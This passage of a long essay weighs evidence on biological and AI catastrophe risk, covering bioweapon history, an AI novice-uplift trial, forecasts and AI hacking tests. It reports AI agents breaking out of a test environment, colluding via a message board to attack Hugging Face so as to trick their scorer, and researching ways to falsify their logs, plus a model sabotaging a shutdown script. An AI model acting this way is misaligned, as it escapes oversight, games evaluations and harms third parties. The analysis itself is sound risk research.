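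Growth may also help defence even if nobody deliberately favours it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software, and found that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. A small army cannot guard a long border, so at first larger armies on both sides make it easier for an invader to break through somewhere. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth in both armies helps the invader much less.

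A simple calculation shows why software might behave in the same way. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The defender fixes every flaw she finds, and the attacker succeeds if he finds at least one that she missed:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 94% |
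| 99% | 9% |

At first, neither the attacker nor the defender finds many flaws. When both have improved, the attacker nearly always finds one the defender missed, but when both are almost perfect, hardly any flaws remain to be used. The risk rises and then falls even though the two are equally skilled throughout, so a civilisation could pass through a time of perils without its people becoming any wiser or more willing to make sacrifices.

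This pattern holds only if the number of flaws is limited and the defender can fix them all. Programmers add new flaws whenever they write new code, which can push a program back towards the dangerous middle of the table. Where a successful attack would end civilisation, even the 9% in the last row is far too high if attackers can keep trying. Biological weaknesses are also harder to fix, because nobody can repair eight billion human bodies overnight the way a company can fix a flaw in millions of computers.

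## What does research on biological risk show so far?

The claim that risk grows with technology is probably easiest to believe in biology, because germs, unlike bombs, can multiply after release. To fit the claim, both the harm one attacker can do and the number of people able to do it must grow. The history of germ weapons supports the first condition better than the second.

### Weapons, attacks and accidents

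The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its work on them until tens of thousands of people took part. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who left for the United States in 1992, said that the programme had stockpiled smallpox virus by the tonne. Some of his claims are doubtful, and nobody has shown that Soviet forces used these weapons in war. But in April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. So by the 1980s a state could probably do enormous biological harm without AI or cheap DNA synthesis.

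Private groups have been far less successful than states at developing biological weapons, even when well funded. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, had thousands of members, assets of hundreds of millions of dollars and a chief biologist with graduate training in virology. Between 1990 and 1995 it made roughly ten attempts to kill people with botulinum toxin or anthrax, none of which is known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell but did not fall ill, because the sect had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, killing 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

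Aum's members knew from published work what they wanted to make, but they could not make it or tell that they had failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that this lack of practical skill has been the main obstacle to biological weapons generally. Unlike nuclear weapons, which are hard to make mainly because the material is hard to get, biological weapons require skill that people mostly learn by working beside someone who already has it.

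The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, fit her argument. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory for many years. He died before any trial, and a later review found that the scientific evidence was not conclusive on its own. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and laboratory from the state.

No private group has killed a thousand people with a pathogen. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, Williams reports that most forecasters started from a base rate of zero for attacks on this scale. They made an exception for attacks by states because Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

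The influenza pandemic of 1977 may have started by accident. The virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950, so it probably came from a frozen sample, released through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Estimates of the deaths run to several hundred thousand. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing after the 2003 outbreak ended, and the Beijing escape led to nine cases and one death. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Many countries do not require laboratories to publish their accidents, so nobody knows whether the rate per laboratory is rising or falling, but more laboratories working on dangerous germs means more chances for one to escape.

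### Cheaper DNA

The cost of reading a human genome fell by a factor of about 180,000 between 2001 and 2022, from about $95 million to about $500, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The price of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly, from roughly $10 per letter of a made-to-order gene around 2000 to less than ten cents now.

In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't threaten people, from DNA that cost about $100,000. Thousands of people could have paid that, but the team's leader had studied this family of viruses for decades. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the leader's experience mattered more than the money, and the number of people able to do such work has grown more slowly than you would expect from falling prices. Lower prices would matter much more if AI could supply the skill, which is why biologists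 worry about it.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI supplies it is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

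Without instructions, the participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. The core sequence consisted of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

AI users did better at some of the work. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have made success much more than 2.6 times as likely.

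The model's estimate of uplift over the whole sequence of tasks is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate shows no sign that uplift multiplies from task to task, which could turn an uplift of 1.4 on each of three tasks into almost 3 over the sequence.

The trial was too small for such a hard test. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The participants also had an easier task than an attacker in some ways, because they did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or join the steps into one project. Still, the results are not wholly reassuring, because nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence in eight weeks of half-days, five of them using only the internet.

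The participants' accounts suggest that AI helped so little because text could not replace watching someone do the work. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, and the AI users' confidence in AI fell over the weeks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another reason. They and a colleague read the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. They report that models from 2026 give correct advice more often. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial understates what a novice could do with AI today.

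Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell task gives this claim some support, because experts had expected most beginners to fail it and more than half succeeded without AI. Most people failed the DNA and virus tasks, which is evidence against the claim. Only a new trial could show how much the results would change with better advice, and nobody seems to have published one with 2026 models.

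### What developers report about newer models

Most of the public evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic ran one small laboratory experiment in 2024 and found no gain from AI, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). A later test, in which people wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, did find a gain. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), and a written plan doesn't test the stage at which Aum failed. The institute found no trial of this kind at six other AI developers.

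In June 2026 Anthropic published its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can stand in for the few world-class experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it said it could not be fully confident of this. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

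The strongest sign of the model's ability came from a defensive exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a response to a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The graders thought the work would have taken about 72 working days without AI. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. AI helped them least with acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps.

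Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July and, with some uncertainty, for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. MCNAIR asked for larger tests with people and for independent assessments in its outside review of the September decision, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. That seems right, since Anthropic is judging its own product, with a handful of teams and no laboratory work. But the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that then requires it to restrict its customers.

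These results suggest that AI helps trained people more than beginners. Trained people can spot the model's errors, which Anthropic's testers found to be frequent and sometimes serious. AI may therefore increase the harm an expert group can cause more than it increases the number of people able to cause harm. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising a *New York Times* article of September 2026, reports that some of the suspicious requests Anthropic had blocked seemed to come from state laboratories. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited. He was less sure about models trained on genetic data. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), researchers have used such models to compose complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria. No one has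 shown that this would work for a virus that infects people.

### What forecasters expect

No engineered pandemic has happened, so the available estimates of its probability are judgments. The most careful attempt to collect them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and then joined mixed teams whose members tried to persuade each other. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that could be checked soon. For some longer-term questions, they rewarded people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

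The organisers asked about the worst biological outcomes only in private surveys, because a public discussion might have produced dangerous ideas. These are the median answers for the period to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered germ kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10% |
| An engineered germ kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
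| A natural germ kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| An engineered germ leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 1% |
| A natural germ leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 2.5 for the mildest outcome and 100 for extinction, and months of argument did not close the gap. Yet both groups thought an engineered germ more likely than a natural one to end humanity. Both also thought biological threats less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

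The experts' 1% is weak evidence. Only seven of them answered the final survey, and eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so they probably attracted people more worried than most biologists. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an engineered germ an 8% chance of killing over 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) by 2050, but their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a germ, or may not have considered the two questions together. Superforecasters have a better record, but it comes from questions about the next year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100.

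*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a later survey by the same institute, asked 46 experts how AI would change the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching teams of experts on a virology test. On one such test, Mythos 5 scored 56% and the average expert scored 22%, so AI may already have reached that level. The fivefold rise the experts expected is well above the upper limit of 2.6 from the laboratory trial. The two figures measure different things, but forecasters had also overestimated how many of the trial's novices would succeed, both with and without AI.

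### Is faster science worth the risk?

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament to ask whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger. He supposes that, perhaps around 2038, biology will make new kinds of attack possible and add a fixed amount, d, to everyone's yearly chance of dying. Pausing science for one year would delay this moment by a year, but people would lose a year's worth of discoveries.

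He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of danger threatens the lives of both, so it costs 2d lifetimes of well-being. A year of science makes the grandchild's life better by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The two sides balance when

d = (0.125% + 0.261%)/2 ≈ 0.2% a year.

Clancy's fuller versions give a break-even point of roughly 0.12 to 0.15%. From the tournament he derives an added risk of 0.0021% a year for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts. COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of humanity in 2021, so the superforecasters' figure roughly equals one more such year every half-century, and the experts' figure one every two and a half years. Even the experts' figure is well below the break-even point, so on this accounting science should continue.

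Extinction can reverse the result, because it also prevents all future lives. The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.0228% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.0002%. With the experts' figure, slower science is better in one version of the model if the future is worth more than a century of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figure, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. His model cannot be used to determine who is right, but in it the argument for slowing biology down depends almost entirely on the small chance of extinction, on which the forecasters disagree most.

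He also found that both groups' answers imply a lower yearly risk from engineered germs after 2050 than in the two decades before, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. The pattern is weak, and some forecasters may have expected AI to transform the world by then, for better or worse.

### Do the defences work?

Many of the large companies that make DNA already screen their orders voluntarily. In a test by Esvelt's group, 36 of 38 suppliers still sent disguised fragments of a dangerous virus. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software had missed toxins redesigned by AI, and that after an update it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening can improve, but nobody knows whether it has ever stopped an attack, because would-be attackers who give up leave no record. In late 2026 the US government introduced new rules on ordering synthetic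 DNA, which biosecurity experts welcomed cautiously, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Early detection has succeeded at least once. In 2022 British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage, health services offered young children extra vaccine, and no child in the city is known to have been paralysed. But the laboratories were testing for polio, whereas Esvelt recommends untargeted sequencing, which is harder and has yet to be the first method to detect a pandemic.

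Cleaning the air has worked well in some experiments and less well in others. Ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia classrooms greatly reduced measles among the pupils around 1940, but later school trials had weaker results, partly because children also infect each other on the bus. In a Peruvian hospital, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Without treatment, 35% of the animals caught the disease, compared with 9.5% when the ward had ultraviolet lamps. Lamps that cut infection by that much could slow the spread of any airborne germ if enough buildings had them before it arrived.

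Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's sequence. Vaccines saved over 14 million lives in their first year according to one well-known model, but only 2.5 million up to 2024 according to a later study. Other modellers calculated that having vaccines within 100 days could have saved about eight million more lives. Even 100 days might be too slow against several engineered germs released at once, but these gains are far better documented than those from any other defence.

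Which defence works also depends on the attacker. According to the policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), withholding information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

### What this means for models of diffusion

Sotos's hazard rate depends on E, the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P, the chance that each one tries and succeeds in a given year. The evidence constrains one of these values more than the other.

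Skilled people have attempted biological attacks, but rarely. Suppose that 10,000 Americans a year have worked with dangerous germs over the past fifty years, and that the anthrax letters are the only fatal attack by one of them. That is one attack per 500,000 person-years, though a single event is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 20 million. Sotos's figure of one in a million lies inside that range, but the range is for attacks that kill anyone at all. The anthrax letters killed five people, so the chance of an attack that ends civilisation must be far lower.

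The chance that an attempt succeeds is harder to estimate. Aum's ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt even if the attempts had been independent, which they were not. The trial puts an upper limit on how much the AI of mid-2025 improved beginners' chances. If AI multiplied every actor's chance of success by 1.4, a median lifetime of 700 years would fall to about 490, and a factor of 2.6 would reduce it to about 265. Neither would make a remote danger immediate, but the limit does not apply to later models or to experts.

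The forecasts are evidence about the product of E and P. Even if every engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity also ended civilisation, the experts' forecast of 3% by 2100 would imply a median lifetime of about 1,800 years at a constant rate, and the superforecasters' 0.8% would imply about 6,700 years. Sotos expected lifetimes of decades to centuries. If E is 180,000, his count of able authors, P would have to be about 1 in 460 million on the experts' figures and 1 in 1.7 billion on the superforecasters'. The rough estimate from terrorist attacks is fairly close, at 1 in 3 billion, though all three figures involve a lot of guesswork.

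None of the evidence shows how fast E grows, although E's growth rate affects the median lifetime more than its starting value does. DNA prices have fallen quickly, while skill has spread slowly. If AI begins to replace that skill, E could start to grow at a rate closer to that of the fall in prices. The results of a trial with mid-2025 models do not rule out that this has already begun.

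## What does research on AI risk show so far?

AI could affect a civilisation's chance of survival in three ways. A system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing an unintended goal. People might use AI to do harm that was previously beyond them, which would give more actors destructive capacity. People might also use AI for defence, for example to repair software before anyone attacks it. Each needs its own evidence, because one can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot could help a terrorist without having goals of its own.

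### How fast are AI systems improving?

The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. Its researchers pay skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

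METR could not give a more precise estimate because it had nearly run out of hard tasks. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third.

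In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The models do much worse where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

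Figures from real work are lower too. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare exactly. But taking over a country would be more like messy real work than a well-specified test, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to that danger, although OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months.

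AI also speeds up the development of its successors. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

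### A tool for attackers

In biology, the only laboratory trial found that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most a modest gain. The evidence from computer security is newer and more worrying. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, this difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete.

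Those networks were weakly protected. AISI then spent five months building a better-protected one, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. The counts were 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

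*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the better model's median run cost $168. It also lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

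The public versions of these models have safeguards against such use, but some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Haigh expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027, because they have recently lagged the best models by four to six months. By contrast, nuclear weapons took 19 years to spread from one state to five.

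But breaking into a company's network is far from enough to end a civilisation. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack after which some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 disrupted far more organisations at once without causing a collapse. To cause one, an attacker would have to disable power, water or payments in many countries for long enough that people could not repair them, and no test has come close to showing that AI makes this possible.

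### Seven hundred attackers or one?

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about the danger of AI itself. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work by themselves over many steps, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had made contact through a shared message board, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models had hacked their way out of their test environment.

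OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They do not seem to have wanted to harm anyone. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help the group.

In Sotos's model, the hazard rate depends on the number of independent actors, so it matters whether the agents count as 700 actors or as one. They could count as one because most were copies of the same model in similar situations. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in a short summary that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and names a single unreleased OpenAI model as the main one involved. Of the 533 agents active on the board around the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in,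 whereas only about five would have if each had independently had a 1% chance of joining.

But the agents did not all behave alike. Most of the tens of thousands never used the board, and at least one agent that used it refused to take part in the attack. One agent set up the board, and one found the first way into Hugging Face, which hundreds of others then used. Having many copies makes such a rare discovery likely. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to start an attack. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and if the rest then join, the attack has 1,200 participants. The few that found a way would attack alone if the agents were fully independent, and the chance of any attack would be only 0.1% if they were perfectly correlated. Copies that can communicate may therefore be more dangerous than either simple assumption implies, because they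 have many chances to start an attack and can then act as one organisation.

This is only one incident. The three investigators examined only one week of it, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. It was certainly a failure of control, but activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, which suggests that the agents could not keep themselves running without OpenAI's computers.

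### From misaligned AI to extinction

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument from misalignment to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability that each would come true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had:

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Evidence from present systems |
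|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that outperforms them at the most important tasks and carries out its own plans | 65% | Strong for tasks with checkable answers, weaker for judgement |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Strong |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | Some |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Small-scale signs only |
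| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | None |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

The estimates multiply to about 5%. Doubling the two 40% figures would give about 21%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The calculation is useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

Few people dispute the incentives, but there is disagreement about how difficult it is to build safe systems. Optimists point out that today's models learn from human writing and usually understand what people want. In the July incident, however, the agents recognised that the attack was wrong and carried it out anyway, which shows that understanding is not enough. Optimists can reply that the incident involved an unreleased model facing impossible tasks, and that developers can train such behaviour away. But training might also teach a model to hide the behaviour,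 and the agents had already researched ways to falsify the records of their actions.

The argument that AI would seek power, even if nobody gave it that goal, is that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to keep working. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, so the experiment is only weak evidence of a general drive to survive. The sabotage is still the kind of behaviour the argument predicts, although on a tiny scale.

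The premise that AI could defeat humanity is the hardest to test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that ability does not automatically bring power, because institutions adopt new systems slowly and can limit what those systems control. Other AI systems might also help people resist. Cotra takes the opposite view. According to Mother Jones, she expects that if AI research becomes self-reinforcing, the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". METR's and AISI's tests do not show how such a conflict would go.

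Even if Carlsmith's conclusion is right, it does not imply extinction, because people could lose all power and go on living. An argument for extinction also needs the premise that the systems would kill everyone, perhaps to use the land and energy that people need or to stop them from building a rival. Until robots can run power stations and chip factories, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. After that, it might have to give up very little to leave some people alive, though there is no guarantee that it would give up even that.

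The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, found that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do it. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. The July incident, five months after the report came out, makes the early signs harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether AI could win a conflict with humanity or would kill everyone if it did.

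### What forecasters expect from AI

Forecasts of AI-caused catastrophe differ even more than those for engineered diseases. Some of the main results are:

| Forecasters | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
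| Sceptics, 2023 debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| People worried about AI, 2023 debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |

The survey by Katja Grace and colleagues had the most participants, with 2,778 published AI researchers. Their answers depended heavily on the wording. The median estimate was 5% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% in another group whose question specified that people had failed to control the AI. The second estimate should be lower, because it covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen. Many respondents had probably not thought much about the question before.

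The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, organised the debate to find out why informed people disagree so much. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI for eight weeks. They hardly changed their minds, and they disagreed more about how quickly the world can change than about facts that anyone could soon check. When asked about a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years instead of this century, the two groups gave much closer estimates, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

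Even the low estimates would make AI a greater extinction risk than nature. The superforecasters in the tournament put the risk at 0.38%, which is about 0.005% a year if spread evenly from 2022 to 2100. That is about four times the stricter limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 87,000 a year. The experts' estimate of 3% is about 34 times that limit. The low estimates are therefore enough to conclude that technology has raised the risk, though this conclusion still depends on someone's judgement.

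Forecasters have often underestimated AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and its experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a new model, and by March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecasts for software far too conservative. In November METR used a changed set of tasks and found a horizon of about a working week, which is near the top of the range she had thought likely.

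But people can predict capability well and still be wrong about extinction. The institute found that accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to how high people thought the long-term risk was. Some of the newest forecasts can be checked soon. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who fear AI. If neither has happened by the end of spring 2027, that would count against his forecast, though not strongly, since he gave no exact probability.

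### Finding flaws before attackers do

The best evidence that AI can help defenders also comes from software. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the web browser Firefox in two weeks, and its maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them highly severe. Anthropic then had the model try to turn such flaws into working attacks. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, so at that point it was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

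The success at Zero Energy suggests that this advantage for defenders is shrinking. Defenders had also hoped for a head start because Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos Preview. Within a month, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

Repairing a software flaw protects people only once they install the repair. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install updates, and attackers need 20 days to work out from an update how to exploit the flaw it fixes. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even if AI also wrote the repair. Haigh therefore advises organisations to install repairs within hours and to take systems they cannot repair off the internet. Large software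 companies can probably do this, but a small hospital with old equipment may not be able to. Even if AI eventually makes software much safer, the transition could be dangerous for the organisations that update last.

AI can also help people monitor other AI. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues over a thousand transcripts of its agents' work, far more than three people could read closely in six days, so they used AI models to search and sort the transcripts. This works only if the monitoring system is reliable, and a copy of the model under investigation may share that model's faults.

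### Capability is not a hazard rate

A steep rise on a chart of AI capability does not necessarily mean that risk is rising as steeply. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Tests can often show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. A model with a 16-hour horizon is therefore not necessarily twice as capable as one with an 8-hour horizon, and there is even less reason to call it twice as dangerous.

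To estimate a hazard rate, researchers would need to know how often people or AI systems attempt something catastrophic, how often they succeed against real defences, and how often a success leads to collapse. Tests such as AISI's measure success with defences weakened or missing. If AI made attackers four times as likely to succeed, but better backups and faster repairs made each success a tenth as likely to cause a collapse, the hazard would fall by 60%. Nobody has measured these changes for any country or for the world as a whole.

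The absence of a catastrophe so far provides almost no information either. Even if AI had carried a 50% chance of catastrophe in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, there would have been a 6% chance of avoiding one. The early years provide especially little evidence, because the models of 2022 could not have overpowered anyone. If the main danger is a transition risk that arrives with the first system able to defeat humanity, even decades of safe experience with weaker systems could not measure it.

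## Would a collapsed technological society recover?

A catastrophe that ended industry but left survivors would explain a civilisation's permanent failure only if the survivors never rebuilt, or if whatever they rebuilt kept collapsing. If survivors usually rebuild, even frequent collapses are interruptions, however many people they kill. Researchers who have studied this mostly expect some people to survive almost any collapse, but are less sure that the survivors' descendants would ever rebuild industry.

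### Would anyone be left?

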